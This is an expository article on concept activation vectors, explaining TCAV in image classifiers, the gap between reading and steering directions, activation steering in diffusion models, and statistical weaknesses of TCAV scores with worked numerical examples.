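# Concept activation vectors in image classifiers and in generative image models

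## Activations, concepts and the two kinds of network

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that researchers take to represent a property people can name, such as stripes, a smile or old age. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term for image classifiers as part of TCAV, a method for measuring how much a concept matters to a prediction. Other researchers have looked for similar directions in networks that generate images, where adding the vector to the activations should add the concept to the image. In both kinds of network, a direction is useful only if it has the same effect across images. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the network computes, and classifiers and generators compute quite differently.

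### From an image to class scores

A convolutional classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter produces one number at every position, which is high where the patch underneath matches the filter's pattern. The grid of numbers from one filter is called a channel. Other layers shrink the grid. GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels. Its first convolution produces a 112×112 grid with 64 channels, and by the last convolutional stage the grid is 7×7 with 1,024 channels. The network then averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a final linear layer turns the resulting 1,024 numbers into 1,000 raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function converts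 the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

A layer's activation for an image is the layer's output when the network processes that image. Kim and colleagues write the network up to layer $l$ as a function $f_l$ from the image to $m$ numbers, where $m$ is width times height times channels, and the rest of the network as a function from those numbers to the logit of a class. For GoogLeNet's last 7×7 stage, $m$ is 50,176. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a list of 50,176 numbers fixes a point in a space of 50,176 dimensions, where distances, averages and straight lines have their usual definitions. A direction is another list of $m$ numbers, and adding it to an activation moves the point.

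Directions in the classifier's final 1,024 activations have a guaranteed meaning. The zebra logit is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, so a step along the zebra weights raises that logit by the same amount from any starting point. Earlier layers have no such guarantee, but Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, tested how nearly they behave this way. They froze a trained ResNet-50, another standard classifier, and fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the activations at each of 16 depths. The probes' error at naming the image's class fell from 94% at the shallowest depth to 31% at the deepest, with almost no reversals. Training optimizes for linear separability only at the end of the network, so any linear separability in the middle layers is a by-product.

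### From noise to an image

A diffusion model runs the other way, from random numbers to a picture. In the version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) set out in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, training takes a real image $x_0$, picks a timestep $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to one at small $t$ and close to zero at $t = 1000$, where almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and training adjusts its weights to minimize the squared error between its output and $\epsilon$. Generation starts with pure noise at $t = 1000$. Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise and adds back a little fresh noise, and the process repeats down to $t = 1$. Later samplers use far fewer steps, often 50.

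A diffusion model uses the same weights at every timestep, but its input changes, so each layer produces a new activation at each step. A method that adds a vector to a layer's activation must therefore specify at which timesteps to add it and whether the vector stays the same across them.

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net as the denoiser, as did nearly everyone else for some years. The design comes from medical image segmentation. In the original *U-Net* (2015), a contracting path repeatedly halves the grid and doubles the number of channels, and then an expanding path enlarges the grid again. At each stage of the expansion, the network joins on a copy of the feature maps from the matching stage of the contraction. These copies are called skip connections. The deepest and spatially smallest layer is the bottleneck, which the diffusion literature also calls h-space. It is still large compared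 with the latent vectors of older generators, which typically had 512 numbers. In *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026), Lim, Lee and colleagues give the bottleneck's size in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used text-to-image model, as 1,280 channels on a 32×32 grid, or about 1.3 million numbers per timestep.

The networks differ in size, but a more important difference is whether a single space determines the whole output. It does in an autoencoder, which squeezes an image through a narrow layer and rebuilds it from that layer alone. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (Schaerf, 2025) gives the example of a direction with colour images on one side and black-and-white ones on the other. Moving a black-and-white image's point across should return nearly the same image in colour. A diffusion U-Net has no single space of that kind, because its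 activations differ from step to step and its skip connections carry information around the bottleneck.

Several experiments have examined which parts of the network carry which information. *FreeU* (2023) multiplied the main stream and the skip connections by separate factors. Strengthening the main stream suppressed fine detail, and the skip connections carried mostly high-frequency content such as edges and texture. Lim and colleagues also varied the timing. Scaling the skip connections after the first 40% of the denoising steps sharpened contours, whereas scaling either the skip connections or the upsampling blocks early changed what the picture showed.

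Swapping activations between two generated images is a more direct test, which Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) ran on Stable Diffusion in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*. Swapping the bottleneck activation had an almost imperceptible effect, as did swapping the skip connections nearest to it. The next group of skip connections out from the bottleneck carried the spatial layout. When a zebra image received these connections from an elephant image, the zebra took on the elephant's silhouette but kept its stripes. These results are hard to reconcile with the properties that earlier work on smaller models had claimed for the bottleneck. They also mean that a vector may fail to change an image because of where it was added, even if its direction represents the concept well.

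Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a type that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An autoencoder first compresses the image into a smaller grid, which in Stable Diffusion has an eighth of the image's height and width. The diffusion process runs on this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

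Text enters through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token (roughly, per word). Each position in the image grid produces a query $Q$, each token produces a key $K$ and a value $V$, and the layer computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Every image position thus receives a weighted average of the token values, with the most weight on the tokens whose keys match its query. Stable Diffusion takes its token vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) it has such layers at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Most samplers then exaggerate the prompt's effect by classifier-free guidance, which runs the denoiser with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a factor above one. The prompt therefore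 acts at many layers and at every timestep, and a vector added at one layer is a single influence among many.

Newer models replace the U-Net with the diffusion transformer, which Peebles and Xie introduced in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022). *oboro* (2025) dates the change to around 2023. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL use a U-Net, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer. The diffusion transformer cuts the compressed image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so a 32×32 grid cut into 2×2 patches gives 256 tokens. In the largest model, each token is a list of 1,152 numbers and stays that length through all 28 blocks. For models that take text, *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes a variant in which text tokens and image tokens have separate weights but share one attention operation.

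This design never narrows, so it has no bottleneck to examine. Lim and colleagues propose the middle-to-deep self-attention layers as the closest counterpart, arguing that attention averages over tokens and so cancels noise, much as the downsampling convolutions of a U-Net do. This argument about noise does not establish whether concepts have directions in those layers.

### Reading a direction and writing along it

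Calling a vector $v$ the direction for stripes can mean two things. It can mean that the direction can be read, so that the projection $v \cdot a$ of an activation $a$ is high for striped images and low for others. It can also mean that the direction can be written, so that replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, for some step size $\alpha$, and running the rest of the network makes a generative model's output more stripy or moves a classifier's scores as more stripes would. Papers on robot and language models make the same distinction under other names, such as decodability and steerability in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026).

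Being able to read a value from an activation doesn't mean that setting the activation will change the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that takes an input $x$, computes the hidden activation $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. Although $h_1$ always equals $x$, changing it has no effect on the output because its outgoing weight is zero. $h_2$ is zero for every input, so it carries no information about $x$, but setting it to 1 raises the output by 2. Only $h_3$ both encodes $x$ and affects the output when changed.

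Real networks contain plenty of information that a probe can recover but the network does not use. Alain and Bengio fitted linear probes to a small digit classifier before any training, when it could not yet classify digits. A probe on the raw pixels misclassified about 8% of handwritten digits, while probes on the layers of random weights misclassified only about 2%.

A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the concept. If a red mug was the only target object in a robot's training data, a probe for the target's position may have learned the position of red mugs. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that some of the information in a layer describes the input and some of it prepares the output. A probe fitted to labels of the input may well favour the part that affects the output less.

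The clearest measurement comes from a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the model's activations into many separate features and ranked them twice, by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer far more often than removing an equal number of random ones. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's answer.

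Overwriting an activation along a direction can change the output as intended even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. In the three-number network, take the direction that points equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$, and replace an activation's value along it with the value from another input. With $x = 3$ and the other input 5, the activation $(3, 0, 3)$ becomes $(4, 1, 3)$ and the output becomes $2 + 3 = 5$, the same as for the other input. But neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ contributes to the output when the network runs normally. The output changes because the overwrite transfers part of the difference in $h_1$ to $h_2$, which was zero before.

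Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on the choice of coordinates in such a small network, but they found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Overwriting one direction in a middle layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7%. When they overwrote only the part of the direction that has a path to the output, the reduction was 13.5%, and overwriting the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. This matters a great deal for a claim about what a classifier relies on, but hardly at all for steering an image generator, since the picture changes either way.

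### The test for a coherent change

If a unit vector $v$ is a smile direction in a model that generates faces, adding $\alpha v$ to the activations of a hundred different faces should produce a smile on nearly all of them. The smile should widen as $\alpha$ grows and fade when $\alpha$ is negative. Hair, pose, age and background should stay roughly the same. If the faces also get younger, smiling and youth are entangled in $v$.

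A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer and timesteps, also has to do clearly worse than the concept vector. Adding a large enough vector in any direction alters a picture, and a person looking for smiles among altered faces will find some. Fitting a vector to examples doesn't rule this out because, as Kim and colleagues warn, even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV.

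*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the size of the effect, called intervention faithfulness, which requires the output to shift by the amount that the change in the represented value predicts. This is feasible when the property is a number, but a smile has no agreed unit, so for most visual concepts one can only require a steady increase. Even less can be tested with a classifier, because it produces no image to check for side effects. One can still check that a class score moves in the same direction across images, and by more than it does for random vectors.

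Papers on image generators rely on automatic measures for parts of this test, including CLIP similarity and LPIPS. CLIP similarity is the cosine between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text. It rises as a face better matches "a smiling person", but it does not measure what else has changed, and it is a poor check on the number or position of objects. LPIPS is a distance between two images, computed from their activations in a pretrained network and weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. It measures how much an image has changed but not what has changed, so a wanted smile and an unwanted hat both raise it.

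FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images by the mean and spread of their features in an Inception classifier. A low value means that the generated set resembles the reference set, so a steering vector with no effect can score as well as a good one. The value also depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues report 3.17 for their model against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Peebles and Xie caution that small implementation details also affect FID.

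## TCAV and the tests on image classifiers

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) uses class scores to measure a concept's effect on a classifier, since a classifier produces no images to inspect. For example, it takes a direction for stripes and calculates, for each of many zebra photos, whether a small step along that direction would raise the zebra logit. The network needs no retraining, and users can choose concepts for which it never had labels.

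### From example images to a TCAV score

The user starts with a set of images that show the concept, such as photos of striped objects, and a set of random images. For each image, the user records the network's activation at one chosen layer as a list of $m$ numbers. A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ and constant $b$ then learns to separate the two groups. It assigns an activation $a$ to the concept group when $w \cdot a + b > 0$. The boundary between the groups is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line dividing a plane, and $w$ is perpendicular to it and points towards the concept side. Kim and colleagues define the CAV $v_C^l$ for concept $C$ at layer $l$ as $w$ scaled to length one.

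The next step uses images of the class under study, here zebras. Let $a = f_l(x)$ be the activation of image $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, up to the logit of class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept, at image $x$, is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \left.\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\, h_{l,k}\left(a + \epsilon v_C^l\right)\right|_{\epsilon = 0} = v_C^l \cdot \nabla h_{l,k}(a)$$

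The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is a list of how fast the logit changes with each of the $m$ numbers. Its dot product with the CAV is the logit's rate of change along the CAV. Saliency maps, an older way of explaining classifiers, use the same kind of derivative with respect to each pixel to show the sensitive regions of one image at a time.

The TCAV score turns these rates into one number for the whole class. If $X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, the score is the share of them with a positive sensitivity:

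$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

A score near 1 means that a small step along the CAV would raise the class logit for almost every image. A score near 0 means that the step would lower the logit for almost every image, and a score near 0.5 means that it would raise the logit for about half of the images and lower it for the rest.

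Suppose a layer has only two numbers, the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, and five zebra images have the logit gradients in the table below. For the first image, the sensitivity is $1 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.0$. The last column repeats the calculation for a CAV about 16 degrees away.

| Logit gradient | Sensitivity, CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
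| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| **Mean sensitivity** | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **TCAV score** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the original CAV, three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. The mean sensitivity is only 0.06 because the two negative values nearly cancel the three positive ones. If the last sensitivity were −8 instead of −0.8, the mean would fall to −1.38, but the score would still be 0.6. The score can also be 1 when the effects are too small to matter for any prediction. Kim and colleagues note that the score depends only on the signs and that a different measure could include the magnitudes. They preferred the count because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

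Counting signs also makes the score sensitive to small changes in the CAV. Rotating the CAV by 16 degrees hardly changes the mean, but it changes the second image's value from 0.2 to −0.2, which lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.4.

After GoogLeNet's last 7×7 stage, the network only averages each channel and applies a linear layer, so the gradient of the zebra logit at that stage is the same for every image. The logit's sensitivity to a given vector is then also the same for every image, so any vector, even a random one, gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1 there (unless the sensitivity is exactly zero). Agreement between images is informative only at earlier layers, where the gradients can differ.

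### Testing a score against chance

Since any set of images yields a CAV, a high score from a single CAV may be an accident. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new set of random images, and compute a TCAV score for each. A meaningless direction is as likely to raise the logit as to lower it, so its scores should average 0.5. A two-sided t-test compares the observed average $\bar{T}$ with that value:

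$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of runs. The paper also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, in this case two. With the conventional threshold of 0.05, a concept would pass at $p < 0.025$.

With 500 runs, a very small effect can pass the significance test. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, $t$ is about 4.5, which is highly significant even though the logit would fall for nearly half the images. Correcting for two tests is also lenient in a study that covers nine intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, with several concepts for each class.

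The retraining varies the random images but not the concept images, so it can show that a result does not depend on which random photos the user drew. But if most of the striped photos show animals, all 500 CAVs can encode animals as well as stripes, and the test will not detect this.

Later users compared a concept's TCAV scores with scores from random CAVs instead of assuming that random scores average 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train these additional CAVs to separate one random set from another. They compare the two groups of scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances, and require $p < 0.01$. The average random score is often very close to 0.5.

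Software examples use far fewer runs than the paper. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for Captum, a widely used interpretability library, uses 120 images for each concept and four sets of 120 random images. The usage example in Kim and colleagues' released code sets the number of random experiments to two. So few runs are enough to show how the software works, but they give a poor estimate of how much the score varies.

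In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) tested whether larger random sets make CAVs and TCAV scores less variable. They used ResNet-50 with the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted, as well as other networks and types of data. They varied the number $N$ of random images per CAV from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the experiment ten times. The variance of the CAVs and of the sensitivity at a given image fell roughly as $1/N$, but in most settings the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant.

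They attribute this to images with a sensitivity at or near zero. For these images, a tiny change in the CAV is enough to flip the sign of the sensitivity, as it did for the second image in the table. Using more random images makes the change smaller, but if the true sensitivity is zero, either sign remains equally likely. Averaging over $s$ independent runs helps, since the variance of the average falls as $1/s$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed number of random images among several runs to get a stable TCAV score. To get a stable vector, for example for steering, they recommend using as many images as possible for each CAV.

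Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to divide the budget in *$\alpha$-TCAV*. Instead of counting each image as 0 or 1, they give it the value $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the image's sensitivity, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the value changes around $S = 0$. An image with zero sensitivity then contributes one half. In the two-number example, with $\alpha = 1$, the smooth score is 0.52 for the first CAV and 0.53 for the second, whereas the counts were 0.6 and 0.4. Assuming normally distributed noise, they prove that the score from one CAV trained on the full budget, with a suitable $\alpha$, has the same expected value as the average score over several runs. Its variance is no larger, and in their calculation for a single image it is about a third lower.

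The version they consider most principled divides each image's sensitivity by its standard deviation across possible CAVs, which gives the probability, under a flat prior, that the true sensitivity is positive. This handles noise well, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect. With enough random images, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, and even a tiny positive sensitivity again counts as much as a large one. Showing how much a concept matters therefore still requires reporting the sensitivities themselves.

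### Stripes, arms, gender and race

Many of the paper's experiments use relative CAVs. CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, so a step towards one is partly a step towards the other. To get a relative CAV, which separates two such concepts, the user trains the linear classifier on concept $C$ against concept $D$ instead of against random images. With striped, dotted and meshed textures, the negative examples for stripes are the dotted and meshed images together.

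A relative CAV measures a contrast between concepts. For two concepts, swapping $C$ and $D$ reverses the vector and flips the sign of every sensitivity, so the two TCAV scores must add up to one (again barring sensitivities of exactly zero). If "female" scores 0.9 against "male", then "male" scores 0.1 against "female". These scores don't show whether the class depends on signs of women, on the absence of signs of men, or on both.

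Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to every layer of GoogLeNet and to the last three layers of Inception V3, a later network from the same family. They took their concept images from labelled datasets and an image search engine. Some results were expected, such as the concept red being important for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues describe the plotted results in more detail in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Green was important for fire engines as well as red, which they interpret as a geographical bias towards countries with red and green fire engines. That may be right, but the score only shows that moving in the green direction raises the logit. Trees behind the fire engines could conceivably produce the same result.

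At one middle layer of GoogLeNet, the dotted concept had a high TCAV score for the zebra class, but the significance test rejected the CAVs for dotted because they were inconsistent across runs. Among the CAVs that passed, striped was always the most important concept. Someone who had trained only one CAV at that layer could have concluded that GoogLeNet uses dots to recognize zebras.

The dumbbell result has an independent precedent. In *Inceptionism* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network classified the image as a dumbbell. The resulting dumbbells had muscular arms attached, and the researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures for each of several concepts and found that arms had a higher TCAV score for dumbbells than the other concepts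 did. The other concepts included bolo ties, according to Mucsányi and colleagues, so the comparison was not very demanding. Still, the two methods work differently and both link dumbbells with arms, and TCAV did so with only 30 pictures per concept.

Neither network had labels for gender or race, yet both kinds of concept affected the class scores. The female concept was highly relevant to the class "apron". For "ping-pong ball", TCAV quantified an association with race that other researchers had already noticed in example images. Mucsányi and colleagues report that the East Asian and African concepts were the important ones. These results measure the networks' sensitivity to directions that separate photos of different groups of people, not how often the networks misclassify photos of people.

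The scores also varied by layer. For ping-pong balls, the effect of race grew stronger towards the output, while for zebras the texture concepts already had an effect in earlier layers. Kim and colleagues interpret scores near the output as showing a more direct influence on the prediction. But part of the growth could occur because gradients for different images become more alike towards the end of the network, and are identical at the last convolutional stage. This similarity pushes individual scores towards 0 or 1 for any concept.

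The linear classifiers' accuracy at separating concept images from the rest provides another measurement for each layer. The authors tested each classifier on held-out images, a third as many as it had for training. Accuracy for colours was high throughout the network, whereas accuracy for objects, people and other complex concepts rose with depth. This fits the probing results of Alain and Bengio. Accuracy shows only how well a concept can be read from a layer's activations, so TCAV also needs the derivative to measure how the concept affects the network's output.

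### Captions with a known answer

For ordinary photos, nobody knows in advance which concepts a network uses, so it is easy to accept an explanation because it sounds plausible. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss this as confirmation bias. To address the problem, Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they could estimate which concepts the network used independently of the explanation.

The dataset had three classes, zebra, cab and cucumber, and every image had a word written at the bottom. A noise parameter $p$ set how often a random word replaced the correct one. At $p = 0$ every cab image had the word "cab", and at $p = 0.3$ each image had a 30% chance of having a different word, such as "rabbit". The authors trained four networks, each on data with a different noise level. A network could learn to classify by the picture, by the word, or by both.

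To find out whether the networks relied on the picture or the caption, the researchers tested them on images without captions. A network could score well on these only by using the picture, so low accuracy meant that it had depended on the caption. For TCAV, they trained an image CAV on each class's pictures and a caption CAV on images that kept the caption but had all other pixels shuffled.

The networks recognized cabs without captions at every noise level, and the TCAV score of the image concept was correspondingly high. Cucumbers gave a more useful comparison because the networks differed in accuracy. As the captions became less reliable, accuracy on cucumbers without captions rose, and so did the TCAV score of the image concept.

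This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV scores track what a network uses, because the accuracy test does not depend on CAVs. But the experiment covers only four networks and a choice between two very different concepts. The authors rightly call their ground truth approximate. Accuracy without captions shows whether the picture is sufficient, but a network that can classify images without captions may still use a caption when there is one. The experiment also does not show whether TCAV can separate concepts that usually occur together, such as a cab and a street.

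Kim and colleagues used the same networks to compare TCAV with saliency maps. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them maps from two saliency methods for the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each participant saw maps for only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and saliency method. In each task, the participant looked at four images with their maps, used ten-point scales to rate how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

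Participants using the saliency maps identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance between the picture and the caption or chose the wrong one. The share of very confident answers was about the same for wrong answers as for right ones. Whenever one of the two saliency methods conveyed the correct answer, the other did not.

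These results are damaging for saliency maps, at least for this question. They are less informative about how TCAV compares, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The authors compared those scores with the ground truth themselves, whereas crowdworkers had to interpret the saliency maps. TCAV also gives a direct answer to a question about two named concepts, while viewers of a saliency map have to work out the answer by adding up bright pixels.

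### A model for diabetic retinopathy

The last application in the paper is medical. Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, and doctors grade it from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe form). They look for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. Different signs matter at different grades. Kim and colleagues treated these signs as concepts, tested a network that predicts the grade, and discussed the results with a medical expert.

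At grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use for that grade and low for a sign that they do not use. At grade 1, the scores matched medical practice only partly. Microaneurysms, which doctors associate with grade 1, had a high score, but so did a sign that the paper labels HMA, which doctors associate with grade 2 and which appears more often in grade 2 images. The model also often predicted grade 2 for patients with grade 1.

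The expert said that she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at grade 1. Her reaction illustrates the purpose of TCAV, which described the model in terms that a doctor could use without knowing anything about its layers. The link between the HMA score and the wrong grades is plausible but untested. Testing it would require reducing the model's sensitivity to HMA and checking whether it then made fewer errors.

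### Sorted photographs and optimized images

All of these findings depend on the vector for stripes actually representing stripes. Kim and colleagues offer two kinds of pictures as evidence, but neither shows that a step along the vector corresponds to a realistic image with more of the concept.

The first kind comes from sorting photographs by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV that was trained without them. When striped images were sorted by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. The top three necktie images for a "model women" CAV all showed women wearing neckties.

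So the vectors do respond to something related to their names in new images. The CEO example also shows how loose the relation can be, since pinstripes belong to the suits that a CEO may wear and not to the job. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage, because sorting can reveal biases in the concept images. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) point out that images from a dataset, such as these sorted images, do not separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. Sorting also does not change any activations, so it tests only whether one can read the concept along the vector.

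The second kind of picture comes from activation maximization, also known as Deep Dream. The procedure starts from a random image, calculates how each pixel must change to increase the activation along the CAV, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. Kim and colleagues show results for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and the patterns resemble the concepts.

This comes closer to a test of writing, because the image changes. But the procedure searches for any image with a large activation along the CAV and does not constrain the rest of the activation. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation of a particular photo, by contrast, would change that activation only along $v$. The search also begins with noise, so there is no original dog photo whose pose, background and lighting should be preserved.

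The search also does not produce realistic images by itself. Olah and colleagues report that plain optimization yields noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. Mordvintsev and colleagues had the same problem and solved it by requiring the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Adding more such constraints makes the picture look better, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the realism comes from the network or from the constraints.

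A recognizable pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Olah and colleagues found that random directions in activation space often look interpretable too, although less often than the directions of single neurons. Showing that the corgi CAV does better than chance would require mixing its picture with pictures from random vectors and asking people who do not know which is which to pick out the corgi. Kim and colleagues did not do this.

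*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Been Kim co-wrote, raised a more basic doubt. The researchers built networks in which optimized images are entirely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They added a small circuit to a GoogLeNet unit that responds to feathers, to detect whether the input is a natural image or an optimized one. The new unit copied the feather unit for natural images and a donut unit for optimized ones. Visualizing it would therefore show donuts, although it responded to feathers in real photos. Applying the trick to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

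Nobody suspects that ordinary networks contain such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues tested them differently. If an optimized cat image shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as real cat photos in each layer. They found that the network processes optimized images largely along different paths from natural ones. They still consider the method useful for studying units, but a convincing optimized image of a corgi reveals little about how the network processes photos of corgis.

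The sensitivities don't fill the gap either. Each is a slope at a single point, and the slope may change or reverse within a step large enough to see. A longer step can also lead to an activation that no image produces. GoogLeNet's convolutional layers set negative values to zero, so no image can produce a negative number in their output. For example, a step of length one from an activation of $(0, 3)$ along a CAV of $(-0.6, 0.8)$ leads to $(-0.6, 3.8)$, which no image can produce, though the rest of the network will still compute a zebra logit for it.

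A higher zebra logit does not necessarily mean that an image looks more like a zebra, as an experiment in the appendix of Kim and colleagues' paper shows. They altered a noise image and a photo of something else just enough to make the network classify them as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence, but neither looked like a zebra. The TCAV scores for such images had a different distribution from those for real zebras, which Kim and colleagues suggest could help detect such attacks. The experiment also matters for interpreting a CAV, because it shows that a direction can raise the zebra logit without adding anything a person would call stripes.

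## What a classifier's concept vector picks up besides the concept

A CAV is perpendicular to the boundary between images with the concept and other images. Adding the concept to an image can move its activation in a quite different direction. This matters because TCAV uses the derivative along the CAV as its measure of the effect of adding the concept.

### The best separator in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Adding stripes to an image raises the first number by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the difference between the group means is $(1, 0)$. Within each group, both numbers also vary for other reasons, such as how bright the photo is, and they tend to rise and fall together. Both groups have the covariance matrix

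$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the groups are normally distributed and equally large, the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors has the weight vector

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means with and without stripes. This vector is about 39 degrees away from the difference of means.

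The second number carries no information about stripes but varies with brightness, so subtracting 0.8 times it from the first cancels much of the variation due to brightness. The gap between the groups is still 1, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6, so accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

The weight of −0.8 helps detect stripes, but a step along $(1, -0.8)$ also lowers the second number, and adding stripes does not. If the gradient of the zebra logit is $(0.5, 1)$, adding stripes raises the logit by 0.5. The derivative along $(1, -0.8)$ is $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, so TCAV would count this image as one where stripes lower the logit.

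Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) make this argument about CAVs in general in *Navigating Neural Space*. They borrow two terms from neuroimaging, where the same problem arises, and call the separating vector a filter and the direction of change a pattern. A filter predicts the concept label from the activation. To find the pattern, they reverse the regression and predict each number in the activation from the label. They prove that, for a yes-or-no label, the solution is the difference of means.

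A change of scale also affects the two vectors in opposite ways. If one number in the activation is multiplied by 1,000, the concept's effect on that number and its entry in the difference of means also grow 1,000 times larger, but its weight in an unpenalized logistic regression is divided by 1,000. Rescaling all the numbers to a similar range beforehand reduces this problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues, people who train CAVs usually skip that step.

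### Inserted timestamps and synthetic birds

To test whether real networks have this problem, Pahde and colleagues used concepts whose direction they could measure. They inserted timestamps into photos of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds in which one part, such as a yellow beak, defined each class. For each image, they recorded the activation with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, an older classifier, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the vector from a support vector machine (SVM), the usual linear classifier for CAVs, although the SVM vector was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

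The alignment result follows partly from how alignment is measured. The difference of means estimates the average of the paired differences, so it should score best whenever the two groups are otherwise alike. The results of using the vectors are more informative.

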